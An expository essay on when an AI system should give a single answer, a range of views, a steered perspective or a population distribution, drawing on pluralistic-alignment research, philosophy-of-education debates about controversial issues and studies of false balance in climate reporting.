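# Which form of answer suits which question: single answers, ranges of views, chosen perspectives and population distributions in AI systems

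## What forms can an answer take when people disagree?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a prompt. People ask these programs what a drug does, whether a tax is fair, how a Stoic would take the loss of a job, and what the voters of a district think. The evidence supports one answer to some of these questions, but informed people disagree about others. When they disagree, a model can use one of four response forms. It can state one conclusion as correct, set out the range of views that reasonable people hold, argue from a perspective the user has specified, or reproduce the proportions in which a population would give each answer. Choosing between these forms is separate from how much the model has learned. A well-informed model can still give only a conclusion when the user needs to see the arguments. It may also list arguments in reply to a user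 who needs a fact.

Alignment research tries to make AI systems work in line with human intentions and values. Developers usually tune a chat model by collecting people's ratings of sample replies and training the model towards replies that score well. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, object that this method fits the model to an average preference and treats the differences between people as noise. They propose pluralistic alignment, in which the model should represent those differences, and define three ways to do so: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, credit that paper with first formalising Overton pluralism. By October 2026 Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, had collected 70 works on pluralistic alignment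 and related subjects. Most of those they could classify dealt with steerable or distributional pluralism, and very few with Overton pluralism.

### The four forms defined

The definitions need only a little notation: M is the model, x a query and y a response.

A **single answer** is one y that the model states as correct, so M(x) = y. Sorensen and colleagues do not list it among their pluralistic forms, but it is the baseline they argue against for questions with several reasonable answers. A single answer can express uncertainty, as in "There is a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow". The 70 per cent describes the strength of the evidence, not how many people expect rain.

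**Overton pluralism** takes its name from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of policy ideas that the public finds acceptable at a particular time. Sorensen and colleagues stretch the term to cover any question. Let Y be the set of possible answers, and let R contain every pair of a query and a reasonable answer to it (reasonable meaning, roughly, that the answer has suggestive evidence or substantial public support behind it). The window for a query is then

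W(x) = {y ∈ Y | (x, y) ∈ R}

and a model is Overton-pluralistic if M(x) = W(x). In words, the model gives every reasonable answer and no unreasonable one, either as a set of separate responses or as one response that synthesises the whole set. The equals sign is strict in both directions: a reply fails if it leaves out a reasonable position, and it also fails if it pads the list with a position from outside the window. Sheer variety of wording is no help, because ten paraphrases of one position still cover one position.

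**Steerable pluralism** adds a second input, an attribute that the response should reflect, such as a culture, a school of philosophy or a particular value. Let A be a set of such attributes. A model M is steerably pluralistic with respect to A if, for any query x and any attribute a in A, the response M(x, a) faithfully reflects a, meaning that it is consistent with a or follows from it. The attribute need not be true or popular, although the paper allows that developers may want to rule some attributes out. Some attributes also allow more than one faithful answer. A sufficiently definite ethical theory may allow only one answer to a hard moral case, but "answer as a Brazilian would" allows many, since Brazilians disagree with one another. For these looser attributes, the paper suggests applying the Overton window within the perspective.

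Researchers disagree about whether this form includes personalisation. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, say it does, because a personalised model follows the values of one user. Wu and Bodhwani keep the two apart, arguing that predicting one person's preferences well does not show that a system represents disagreement in a wider population. The disagreement is partly about classification, but there is also a practical difference in whether the user has specified a perspective. A user who types "answer as a utilitarian would" has done so, unlike one whose politics the system guesses from old conversations and uses to adjust its replies unasked.

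**Distributional pluralism** concerns frequencies. Let G be a reference population, the group of people whose answers the model is meant to represent. The model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to G if it is as likely to give the response y to the prompt x as G is. Wu and Bodhwani write the condition as

P_M(y | x, g) ≈ P_H(y | x, g)

where P_M is the probability that the model gives answer y, P_H is the share of people who give it, and g names the group in question. The right-hand side comes from surveys or other observations of people, so the target is itself an estimate. Ziems and colleagues put the idea more plainly: if 70 per cent of a population holds an opinion, the model should produce that opinion 70 per cent of the time. This 70 per cent is a different kind of number from the one in the weather forecast. It counts people, and it would stay at 70 if all of them were wrong.

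The definition also describes a property that readers can't check from a single reply, as they can with Overton coverage. To see a distribution, someone has to put the same question to the model many times or inspect the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer.

### One contested question in each form

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three forms of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand car-free streets. Position A is to expand them broadly, B is to expand them with exemptions, and C is to keep current access. The positions and the percentages below are hypothetical.

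A single answer might be "Yes, the city should expand them broadly." A person could reasonably hold that view, but a resident who is trying to make up her mind would not learn from this answer that views B and C exist.

The Overton reply covers all three positions. It might explain that supporters of A care most about safety and air quality, that supporters of B worry about deliveries and people who cannot manage without a car, and that supporters of C doubt the change is worth the disruption. Every user gets the same three positions, but does not learn how much support each one has unless the reply includes it. For this reason, Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or the certainty behind each answer, though they note that the models of the time did so poorly.

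For the steerable reply, the user supplies a condition. In the survey's example, the condition is to prioritise access for people with limited mobility, and the reply has to explain that priority and follow it coherently. It does not have to reach any particular position, since the priority could lead to B, with exemptions for disabled drivers, or to C. Someone could even use it to argue for A, if wheelchair users would get about more easily on streets without parked cars. A reply that opens with mobility but then bases its decision on shop takings would not follow the condition.

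A model that gives distributional replies matches the share of the reference population that holds each view. If 50 per cent favour A, 30 per cent B and 20 per cent C, a model asked a thousand times gives A about 500 times, B about 300 times and C about 200 times. Each reply contains only one position, so a resident who receives C can't tell from it that half the city favours A. This is a strange way to advise her, though it works well for simulating a thousand residents.

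Readers also can't interpret the shares without knowing which population they describe. People who live in the centre may well divide differently from people who drive into it. Wu and Bodhwani therefore treat the choice of population as separate from the choice of form, and point out that a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey.

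### A settled question in the same forms

People can disagree even when the evidence is not in dispute. Antibiotics work against bacterial infections but do not kill viruses, which cause colds and flu. *Antibiotic use dropped post-COVID* (Yanatma, 2023) reports on a survey by Eurobarometer, the European Union's public opinion polling series, conducted in February and March 2022. Half of the respondents in the EU knew that antibiotics do not kill viruses, 39 per cent thought that they do, and 11 per cent said they did not know.

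A user who asks whether antibiotics will help a cold needs a single answer, which is no, with an explanation of what antibiotics are for. A distributional model working as defined, with the EU public as its reference population, would give about 39 users in every hundred the answer that antibiotics kill viruses, and another eleven the answer "don't know". Its accuracy would also change with public knowledge. The ECDC, the EU's disease control agency, puts the share of correct answers at 36 per cent in 2009, 40 per cent in 2013 and 43 per cent in 2016, so a perfectly matched model would have given the correct answer more often over those years, even though the pharmacology had not changed.

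A range of views does not help the user either. Only one answer here is reasonable, so a correct Overton reply is the same as a single answer. Including other answers would present a common mistake as a legitimate view. The 2024 definition creates this risk because it lets an answer count as reasonable on public support alone. Read literally, it might treat the support of 39 per cent of Europeans as enough.

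Steering doesn't help this user either. A value such as thrift or patient autonomy may change what someone does about a cold, but it doesn't change whether antibiotics treat one. If the model is steered toward the false belief itself, a faithful reply says that antibiotics work, which is useful to a novelist writing a character who hoards amoxicillin. The Eurobarometer shares can likewise help a health ministry test the wording of a campaign. Both want something other than the fact, but someone who wants to know whether antibiotics will work on his flu needs the single answer.

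Sorensen and colleagues agree that there may be less need for pluralism where there is a single correct objective to optimise, such as a system's efficiency or performance in a two-player game. These examples concern goals, and the paper does not work through a factual question like the one about antibiotics, but the same reasoning applies.

### What each form is for

The 2024 paper suggests uses for each of its three forms, and recommends Overton pluralism mainly for advice. It cites evidence that language models give advice confidently but inconsistently, and that this advice affects users' later judgements. A reply that lays out several considered judgements should make users deliberate more. The paper also suggests using Overton pluralism to help people check a model's work, including cases with one true answer, and for tasks such as writing mathematical proofs, where several approaches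 can reach the same result. So a range can be useful even on a settled question, provided it consists of different ways to reach the answer.

Steerable pluralism suits customisation and creative work. A writer may want a draft that reflects her own outlook, or a dialogue between characters who share none of it. The paper also lists mental health applications, where a developer might steer a model towards therapeutic values, and structured deliberation, where the model presents different perspectives in turn.

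Distributional pluralism suits simulation and survey research, such as modelling how a population behaves, piloting a questionnaire before paying for human respondents, or studying the internet as a cultural artefact. "A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" describes it as a poor fit for customer support, where a company needs tight control over what the model tells people. A model that samples from a range of opinions could give customers different answers to the same question about a refund.

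The paper states that none of the forms is desirable in every case, and that a single model may be unable to satisfy all of the definitions, since Overton pluralism may conflict with distributional pluralism. The paper does not derive this conflict, but the car-free streets example shows how it arises. An Overton-pluralistic model always answers with an overview of A, B and C, so the overview has probability 1. In the population, everyone answered A, B or C and nobody gave an overview, so its probability there is 0. The two distributions do not overlap. Conversely, a model that samples its answers in the proportions 50, 30 and 20 omits two reasonable positions from every reply. Steering conflicts with both forms. If the user has asked for an answer that puts limited mobility first, neither a reply that gives equal weight to people with other priorities nor one drawn at random from the city's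 opinions follows that instruction. The demands coincide only in special cases, such as when the whole population gives the one reasonable answer and the specified perspective also leads to it.

A long reply could describe the three positions, quote the poll, and close with a paragraph on mobility, and for a city councillor that may be the best reply available. By the definitions, it is still an Overton reply with extra information, because it reports the population's distribution without reproducing it. A researcher who wanted a thousand simulated residents would receive a thousand identical briefings. Wu and Bodhwani likewise warn against treating the percentages a model states as interchangeable with the answers it samples. Someone willing to accept stated percentages as a population distribution can get both the distribution and a range of views in one reply. The forms then conflict mainly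 when the user needs one short answer at a time, as in a simulated survey.

One system can still use different forms for different prompts. Fu, Son and Bogunovic describe an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, which combines a general model with several smaller models of particular communities and uses another model to merge their contributions into an overview. Wu and Bodhwani cite the same system as one that pursues more than one form, but they caution that systems with different goals "need not share a single optimum". A model that estimates public opinion should preserve the proportions of views it finds, while a tool for public deliberation may deliberately bring neglected arguments forward. A developer can build both into one product, but each prompt still has to go to one or the other.

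## What makes a question settled or contested?

To choose the right response form for a prompt, a developer needs to know whether the question has more than one defensible answer, and why. Disagreement is one possible reason, and another is that the answer depends on details the question leaves out. The voting age, for example, is 16 in Austria and 18 in the United States.

### Why a question can have more than one answer

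The question about the voting age is underspecified because it leaves out the country. Once the asker names one, there is a single answer. Other questions can be much vaguer. *Search Plurality* (Dudy, 2025), which proposes that search engines show labelled categories instead of a ranked list, gives the example query "how can I do AI". The person might want to use AI at work, improve her programming or find a project to try at home. She presumably knows which she means, so a model can ask her or answer the most likely interpretation.

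Some questions have several correct answers even when the wording is clear. "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four, and any of them will do. Dudy also considers a tenant asking who can help her avoid eviction. A relief scheme and a grassroots group might both help, so she may want the whole list, but the answers do not contradict each other.

People give opposing answers to questions of taste. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, notes that a teacher can mark "2 + 2 = 5" wrong in an exam, but not "blue is nicer than pink". Someone who prefers pink need not think a neighbour who prefers blue is mistaken.

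Some questions are contested because the evidence is inconclusive. At least one side is mistaken, but nobody can yet show which. For example, economists may disagree about whether a particular rise in the minimum wage reduced employment. It either did or didn't, and better data could settle the question.

Better data may not settle a question when values conflict. Dudy's example is "who should I vote for in this upcoming election and why?" Two voters could agree on everything each candidate would do in office and still vote differently, because one cares most about taxes and the other about hospitals. Unlike people with different favourite colours, they often think the other is wrong, and the winner's policies will apply to both.

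A question about public opinion can look contested even though it is factual. *The Importance of Public Meaning for Political Persuasion* (Woodly) reports that 51 per cent of respondents to the 2015 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, said that sexual relationships between people of the same sex were wrong at least some of the time. Respondents were almost evenly divided on the moral question, but the share who held this view is a fact that doesn't depend on the reader's values. The figure has a margin of error and applies to one population in one year. Questions about what the law is are also factual. The Supreme Court made same-sex marriage legal in all 50 states in 2015, and opponents of the ruling can report that as accurately as supporters. If a model responds to "What do voters think of X?" with the arguments for and against X, it hasn't answered the question.

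Many prompts contain more than one of these types of question, such as whether a minimum wage reduces employment and whether the user's state should raise it. Anyone judging whether such a prompt is settled has to judge each part separately.

### The 2024 definitions of correct and reasonable answers

Sorensen and colleagues' roadmap for pluralistic alignment distinguishes correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable, and so part of the Overton window, if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive or if significant swaths of the population would agree with it.

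Each "or" joins a test of evidence to a test of popularity, and the two can give opposite results. On the question of whether humans evolved from earlier species, "yes" belongs to C because the evidence verifies it. But in a population where significant swaths reject evolution, "no" belongs to R, and therefore to the window, so an answer that is false beyond reasonable doubt also counts as reasonable. "Yes" might not be in the window at all. The evidence test for R requires *inconclusive* evidence, and the evidence for evolution is conclusive, so "yes" can qualify as reasonable only through popular support. In a country where hardly anyone accepted evolution, the window would include "no" but not "yes".

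Sorensen and colleagues can't have wanted this. They introduce reasonable answers for queries that have no single established correct answer, so they probably want developers to look for a correct answer first and build a window only if there isn't one. Following that order would resolve the problem with evolution, though the numbered definitions don't include it. The clash inside C would remain, because if the evidence verified one answer while an overwhelming majority believed the opposite, both would count as correct. For much of history, this would have happened with the question of whether the Earth moves.

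A popularity clause is still useful because no experiment can conclusively verify that cruelty is wrong, so without the clause no moral answer could count as correct. Developers can also measure popularity. The paper suggests surveying people for their answers, grouping similar ones, and then polling again on which are reasonable. An answer would need a minimum level of support to enter the window. The paper also allows for other top-down filters, such as safety rules, and warns that a badly drawn window may lead to false balance.

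It gives no figure for the minimum, and it is hard to see how any figure could work. A threshold of 40 per cent would barely exclude the belief that antibiotics kill viruses, which had 39 per cent support in the Eurobarometer survey. It would also exclude two of the three positions in the car-free streets example, which were reasonable but had only 30 and 20 per cent support. A threshold low enough to admit those two would also admit the mistake about antibiotics. So a developer who sets the window by polling still needs another way to tell a common error from a reasonable minority view.

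### Do people in fact disagree?

Philosophers of education have argued about a similar problem for more than fifty years, because teachers also have to decide whether to present a question as settled or contested. They call teaching directive when the teacher intends to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and nondirective when she intends not to. Directive teaching roughly corresponds to a single answer from a model, and nondirective teaching to a range of views.

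In 1971 Charles Bailey proposed what later writers call the behavioural criterion, under which an issue is controversial if a number of people disagree about it. *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion* (Bertucio, 2016) describes it as seemingly straightforward to apply, which is its main attraction. A teacher or developer can observe disagreement without deciding who is right, and so has less opportunity to close a debate just because they favour one side.

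The standard objection to Bailey's behavioural criterion is that it makes whether the Holocaust happened a controversial issue, because some people deny it. Bertucio mentions a 2014 case in which Californian eighth-graders, aged about 13, had to examine whether the Holocaust occurred or was made up for political and financial gain. The criterion would permit that assignment. Petrovic (2016), in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy*, asks how many people must disagree, and whether their disagreement must be reasonable. Any number has the same problem as the polling threshold, and requiring reasonableness means the criterion no longer relies on observation alone.

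The criterion can also give the wrong answer when nobody is arguing. Petrovic summarises work by Richard Hartsell and Susan Harden on ability grouping and the resegregation of American schools. They argue that controversy over these policies has faded although the underlying problems remain, so the silence is a sign of regress.

The U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises a chapter in which Robertson distinguishes disputes between experts and a significant part of the public from disputes among experts alone. Evolution is an example of the first kind. A technical dispute that only specialists follow is an example of the second, and we can't infer the state of the evidence from the public's silence on it. This distinction is more informative than Bailey's simple yes or no, but it depends on a judgement about who counts as an expert.

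### Can both sides be reasonable?

In 1981 Robert Dearden proposed a different criterion, which Michael Hand defended in an influential 2008 article. Under this epistemic (knowledge-based) criterion, an issue is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without going against reason. Bertucio quotes Dearden as using "reason" to mean the public knowledge, standards of criticism and methods of checking that people have developed up to a given time. An issue can therefore stop being controversial as knowledge grows. For example, people could once legitimately dispute what the far side of the Moon is like, but they can no longer do so for much of it.

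Hand's defence, as Tillson reconstructs it, has one argument about settled matters and another about open ones. If a teacher stays neutral on a settled matter despite compelling arguments for one side, pupils get the idea that evidence does not decide what they should believe. Hand adds that if a teacher is neutral wherever people disagree, pupils will conclude that consensus is what justifies a belief. On open matters, evidence alone cannot compel belief, so a teacher who gets the class to accept one view must have used something else, which Hand regards as indoctrination.

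Both arguments claim too much. Tillson endorses a reply by Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith, who point out that a maths teacher can set a problem and hold back the answer without suggesting that reason is unimportant. He adds his own objection to the argument about open matters, which is that someone can have good enough grounds to believe a thing even if others could reasonably doubt it on the same grounds. A teacher who passed those grounds on honestly would not be indoctrinating anyone.

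Tillson still defends the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, those that a person is likely to suffer for being wrong or uninformed about. He imagines a heavy smoker in a world where only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. The smoker develops lung cancer and asks his doctor why nobody told him. The doctor replies, "You never asked." Tillson thinks the people who knew had a duty to tell others. This seems a better reason than Hand's for applying the criterion to language models. A school has to shape its pupils' habits of thought, and adults rarely want that from a chatbot, but a false belief about smoking is as dangerous to an adult as to a pupil.

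Tillson also wants expert consensus before a teacher presents a claim as true. He allows that Darwin may have had knowledge about natural selection while other scientists were still divided, and that a religious believer may have religious knowledge now. But most teachers pass on what others have found and can't tell which lone dissenter is right. A language model that draws on its training text is in much the same position.

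The hardest objection to the epistemic criterion is that people also disagree about what is contrary to reason. The philosopher David Archard argued that even sincere, careful reasoners may never agree on which reasons are good. Hand replied that in most areas of life such people have agreed, including on the quality of moral reasons. Bertucio finds this hard to reconcile with public debate about abortion, euthanasia or torture. He draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who held that the parties to modern moral disputes reason consistently from different premises, with no shared standard for judging between them. If MacIntyre is right, people who declare a moral question closed are only stating their own premises. The majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will then decide what counts as controversial, and the epistemic criterion becomes the behavioural one. Dearden conceded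 that serious people might disagree about whether a matter was controversial at all, but took comfort in the thought that they usually do not.

Bertucio's examples weaken the criterion less than he suggests. If careful people cannot agree on which reasons about abortion are good, then abortion is contested under the criterion, which seems right. MacIntyre's argument does not apply to the age of the Earth, because people share methods for checking it. The objection matters most when people disagree about whether a moral question is closed. Hand (2025), in *Revisited*, reviews the criticisms of his article and still defends the criterion.

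Warnick and Smith object to reducing teaching about controversy to a choice between endorsement and neutrality. Tillson quotes their recommendation of "soft-directive" teaching, in which the teacher says which position she finds most reasonable and why, and asks the class to consider how she might be wrong. He worries that sustained advocacy of this kind would still push pupils towards views that others can reasonably reject.

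### Do public values decide the matter?

Petrovic defends a political criterion, under which an issue is controversial when the public values of a liberal democratic state do not entail an answer to it. Racial equality before the law is not controversial by this criterion, because the state's own principles require it. The advantage of this test is that nobody has to settle deep questions about moral truth to apply it. A public school that teaches children from religious and secular families can appeal to principles that the state already asks all of them to live by. The same could be argued for a company whose model serves people of every outlook.

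According to Bertucio, Hand objects that teaching liberal values on the state's authority relies on politically legitimate coercion instead of reasons, and so violates pupils' autonomy. Bertucio adds that liberalism is one position among several, has serious critics, and has not been justified as a standard for judging the others. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding the Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, criticizes the related view that schools should teach as true only what politically reasonable citizens can accept. He argues that this view either has absurd consequences or must undermine itself to avoid them. AI developers face a practical problem too, because people also use their models in countries that are not liberal democracies.

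Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, who studied how American high-school teachers handle politics, prefer what they call the politically authentic criterion. In *Excerpts from The Political Classroom*, they count a political issue as controversial when it has traction in public decision-making, for example on ballots, in courts, in legislatures or in party platforms. This is stricter than Bailey's criterion because a view doesn't qualify just because people discuss it, so Holocaust denial would not normally count.

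Their reasons amount to a reply to Hand. Pupils will soon be voters, and Hess and McAvoy want them to understand the political world they live in, weigh issues fairly and form reasonable views of their own. Pupils will have to decide on ballot measures even if a philosopher has shown that the arguments for one side fail. Bertucio says that Hess and McAvoy would accept debates involving irrational positions for this purpose. Hand could answer that pupils can learn what a movement claims without their teacher treating its claims as sound, since "What do supporters of the measure argue?" is a descriptive question. A teacher or developer can use the politically authentic criterion to identify the disputes people need to hear about and then apply the epistemic criterion to decide which positions deserve to be presented as reasonable.

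### Six questions under the four criteria

The table applies each criterion as literally as possible, with Petrovic's version standing for the political one.

| Question | 2024 definitions | Epistemic | Behavioural | Political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How old is the Earth? | Settled by verification, but a popular false answer also counts as reasonable | Settled | Contested | Contested, since public values entail no age |
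| Did humans evolve? | The same clash | Settled | Contested | Contested, for the same reason |
| Was slavery wrong? | Settled by overwhelming agreement | Settled | Contested if a few defenders are enough | Settled by liberty and equality |
| Is abortion wrong? | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested, unless public values favour one side |
| Does a minimum wage reduce employment? | Contested, on inconclusive evidence | Contested | Contested | Contested, since public values entail no number of jobs |
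| What is the best pizza topping? | Contested | Contested | Contested | Contested |

Tillson mentions that many evangelical Christians claim the Earth is 6,000 years old. This disagreement is enough to make the Earth's age contested under the behavioural criterion, but the geological evidence settles it under the epistemic one. The political criterion oddly makes it contested too, because no constitution or democratic principle entails an age for the Earth. The political criterion therefore makes sense only for moral and political questions, and factual ones need a different criterion.

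Even for evolution, related questions may still be open. Petrovic describes an essay by Ronald Lee Zigler, who accepts that the scientific question may be settled but finds real philosophical and policy debates around it. A user who asks whether evolution leaves room for God is asking a contested question, unlike one who asks whether humans share ancestors with chimpanzees.

The minimum wage is contested in every column, but part of the difficulty is that the question is too general. A small rise in a rich city may have different effects from a large one in a poor region, and the same rise may have different effects after one year than after ten. If the asker specifies the size of the rise, the place and the period, the evidence may support a firmer answer.

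The criteria give the same result for pizza toppings as for abortion, because people disagree about both and no preference for a topping is contrary to reason. They don't distinguish differences in taste from conflicts of values, so a model that used them alone might treat the case for pineapple as seriously as the case for a right to life. A developer therefore also needs to identify the type of question. The epistemic criterion works best for deciding whether rival answers are reasonable, since it alone gives a sensible result in all six rows. The behavioural criterion is still useful. If many people believe that the Earth is 6,000 years old, a good single answer might explain how geologists know otherwise.

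### Settled moral questions

The wrongness of slavery is settled under three of the criteria, but on different grounds. Under the 2024 definitions, it depends on how many people agree. A poll of only the free citizens of a slave-owning society might have had the opposite result, although the phrase "across various backgrounds" should require polling the enslaved people too. Under the political criterion, it depends on living in a state committed to liberty and equality, so the criterion gives no reason to condemn a state that never had those commitments.

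Under the epistemic criterion, the question of slavery is instead settled if no one can defend slavery without going against reason. Its defenders relied on false claims about the abilities of the people they enslaved, or ignored those people's interests for no reason they could justify to them. Without these faults, little of their case remains. Abortion is contested under this criterion because people can get the biology right, consider everyone involved, and still disagree about the moral status of a fetus or the claims of the woman carrying it.

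Bertucio argues that Dearden's definition cannot support this reasoning, because if reason is whatever standards a society has developed so far, a society that reasoned badly about morality would be reasonable by those standards. But Dearden's definition includes critical standards as well as accepted beliefs, and a society can fail to apply its own standards. Abolitionists did not need a new logic to point out that the arguments for slavery were bad.

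Some moral questions are harder to classify as settled or contested. Petrovic reports Hand's view that there are no reasonable arguments against homosexuality, which would make the issue settled. Bertucio reports that several of the teachers Hess and McAvoy studied thought the validity of same-sex marriage should be a closed question, but notes that opponents of same-sex marriage see closing it as another move in an open conflict. In *The Procedurally Directive Approach to Teaching Controversial Issues*, Gregory observes that legal, political and ethics scholars disagree even about which framework to use for the question, and he would have students investigate that dispute themselves. Hand need not accept that this disagreement makes the underlying question open, since the scholars could all reach the same conclusion from different frameworks. Still, anyone who tells a model to treat the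 question as closed takes a side on the framework as well as on marriage.

### How questions change type over time and between countries

New evidence can settle a question, as it did for much about the far side of the Moon, or reopen one that people thought was settled. People may also stop arguing because opinion changed with little help from evidence, or because a government silenced one side. From the outside, these cases may look the same as a question settled by evidence.

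Sokal (2026), in *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to “Disciplinary Competence”*, compares Western biology departments today, which do not usually invite creationists to give seminars, with Soviet biology departments in the late 1940s and early 1950s, which did not usually invite geneticists. The Communist Party backed Trofim Lysenko, who rejected the Mendelian account of inheritance through genes, and biologists who contradicted him risked their jobs. In both cases a profession shut out people whose theories and methods conflicted with its own. But Western biologists reached their view after two centuries of open debate about geology, fossils and the origin of species, while the Soviet consensus was the official line.

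Sokal concludes that "settled" has two meanings. A question is settled sociologically when the relevant experts have stopped treating it as open, and epistemically when evidence and argument have established the answer. In 1950, the question of whether inheritance works through genes had the same epistemic status in Moscow and London, but its sociological status differed, judging by what biologists could say in public. The public position in Moscow changed again after Lysenko lost power in the 1960s, and Soviet biologists could return to genetics without needing new evidence that genes existed.

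Sokal is replying to Robert Simpson and Amia Srinivasan, who suggest that universities might one day justifiably refuse a platform to feminists such as Germaine Greer if all credentialed experts came to reject their views on trans women. He objects that this replaces a test of evidence and method with a count of experts. His distinction holds whichever side one takes on that issue. Sokal still accepts expert consensus as fallible evidence for a claim when the experts' methods lead fairly reliably to the truth.

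Some questions have different answers in different countries. Whether same-sex marriage is legal depends on where the user lives, and whether abortion is an active political issue depends on what is before the courts and legislatures there. If a developer used public disagreement to classify factual questions too, a model might tell users in one country that humans evolved but offer users in another a choice of views. Under the epistemic criterion, the model would give both groups the same answer.

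A language model is especially prone to the confusion Sokal describes because it learns from what people have written. If a model were trained only on Soviet biology journals from 1950, nearly all the authors in its training data would agree that the geneticists were wrong. The model could count the papers accurately, but nothing in them would show which authors had been free to disagree.

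## When should the model give a single answer, and what does false balance do?

A model should give a single answer when the evidence supports one conclusion so strongly that the alternatives are unreasonable, even if many people reject it. For example, human activity is warming the climate, but according to Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* (2022), many Americans believe that the crisis isn't real or isn't caused by humans. Presenting both sides of a settled question like this one and letting the user choose is false balance, because it gives a well-supported claim and a poorly supported one the same standing.

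### What a good single answer contains

Suppose a user writes, "Are humans really causing climate change? I keep hearing that it's natural." A good answer might be:

> Yes. Burning fossil fuels and clearing forests have caused almost all the warming since the late nineteenth century. The lower atmosphere has warmed while the stratosphere above it has cooled, which is what extra greenhouse gases should cause. A brighter Sun would have warmed both. Natural causes can't explain the present warming, though they did change the climate in the past, for example during the ice ages. The people who still doubt this, including a few scientists, have no other explanation that fits the measurements.

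A falsely balanced answer could be just as polite:

> Scientists have debated the causes of climate change for decades. Many researchers point to greenhouse gases from human activity. Others argue that natural factors, such as solar cycles, play a major role. Both sides cite data, so you may want to explore the arguments and draw your own conclusion.

The arrangement of the second answer is misleading, even though almost every sentence in it is defensible. A few researchers do argue for natural causes and cite data. But "many researchers" and "others" get a sentence each, so the user can't tell that nearly all climate scientists are in the first group. She is also told to draw her own conclusion but given no evidence to base it on.

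The first answer starts with the conclusion and then gives a reason that the user can check. Reasons and named sources matter more for a chatbot than for a health agency. *How corrective messages persuade in AI era*, a study of health misinformation, found that people endorsed a correction less when it came from a chatbot than from a health authority. The study recommends that AI systems tie their corrections to official guidance and professional guidelines.

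The first answer also mentions the doubters, but it says only that some people doubt the claim, which a survey could confirm. Saying "some evidence points the other way" would be a claim about the climate, and a model shouldn't make it unless such evidence exists. A single answer can still discuss the rival claim, which this user has asked about. The same health study found that two-sided corrections had a modest advantage over one-sided ones. Unlike false balance, a two-sided correction shows the reader how the rival claim fares against the evidence.

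### False balance in newspapers

Journalists faced this problem before chatbots existed. In *Balance as bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 news stories about global warming from four leading American newspapers, including the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, published between 1988 and 2002. They classified 340 of these by how they covered the human contribution to warming. Of the 340, 52.65 per cent gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural causes. Another 35.29 per cent included both views but emphasised the human contribution, which Boykoff and Boykoff considered closest to the scientific position. Only 5.88 per cent presented the human contribution alone, and 6.18 per cent stressed the doubts about it. The newspapers' coverage differed from the scientific reports by a statistically significant margin in every year from 1990 onwards.

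Boykoff and Boykoff, citing earlier work by Sharon Dunwoody and Hans Peter Peters, explain that reporters quote both sides because they typically have neither the time nor the expertise to check a scientific claim. Developers can hardly offer the same excuse for a model trained on much of the published science.

The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepts that the newspapers had a false-balance problem, but objects that the 2004 paper confuses what the science says with what people ought to do about it. The paper treats the need for mandatory and immediate action as part of the scientific consensus, although that need also depends on how people weigh costs and risks. The objection does not affect the 52.65 per cent figure, because Boykoff and Boykoff coded coverage of the causes separately from coverage of action. Developers could easily repeat the paper's mistake. A model that gives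 a single answer on what causes warming should not answer with the same certainty whether a country should tax carbon.

The 2004 figures describe newspapers of a generation ago, and McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, warn that other researchers often cite them as evidence of a continuing problem. They examined 17 newspapers in Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States from 2005 to 2019. Of the 2,662 articles that took a position on the causes of climate change, 2,397 (90 per cent) presented human activity as the main driver. Only 150 were falsely balanced, and 113 denied the human role or called it negligible. The samples are not strictly comparable, since the later one includes letters and editorials, but false balance had clearly stopped being the normal way to report the subject. The exceptions were concentrated in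 historically conservative papers such as Canada's *National Post* and Britain's *Daily Mail*.

### How two quotations can distort a consensus

Counting articles shows what newspapers printed but not how it affected readers. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested that effect on people who already knew exactly how many experts held each view.

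In one experiment, 402 Americans recruited online each saw one of four economic statements, along with the percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. The economists mostly agreed on two of the statements. For example, 93 per cent accepted that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and only 2 per cent disagreed. They were divided on the other two. For example, 38 per cent agreed that a higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 per cent disagreed. One group of participants saw only the percentages, while the other also read a comment from an economist on each side.

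Participants who read the comments saw less agreement among the economists on the high-consensus statements, even though the comments didn't show how many economists held each view and the percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference on the divided statements. Whether the percentages came before or after the comments made no significant difference to how much agreement participants saw.

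Koehler found a similar effect in three experiments with film reviews. Participants estimated a film's overall score on a review website from its numbers of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Those who also read excerpts from the best and worst reviews gave good and mediocre films more similar estimates. The effects were modest, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the average estimate for the good films was 88.4 out of 100 with the excerpts and 90.0 without them. The effect was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, which forced them to read it. People who read a chatbot's prose may also pay more attention to the arguments than to a percentage.

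Koehler offers several possible explanations. People may fail to discount a comment even when they know that someone chose it because it dissents. They may move towards the midpoint between two opposing views, or any visible conflict may make them less confident. His experiments don't show which explanation is right, and they measured what people thought about the experts, not what they believed about the economy. They do suggest that when an answer accurately states a 97 per cent consensus and then gives each side a paragraph, the two paragraphs may weaken the effect of the percentage.

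### Can a weight-of-evidence statement repair the damage?

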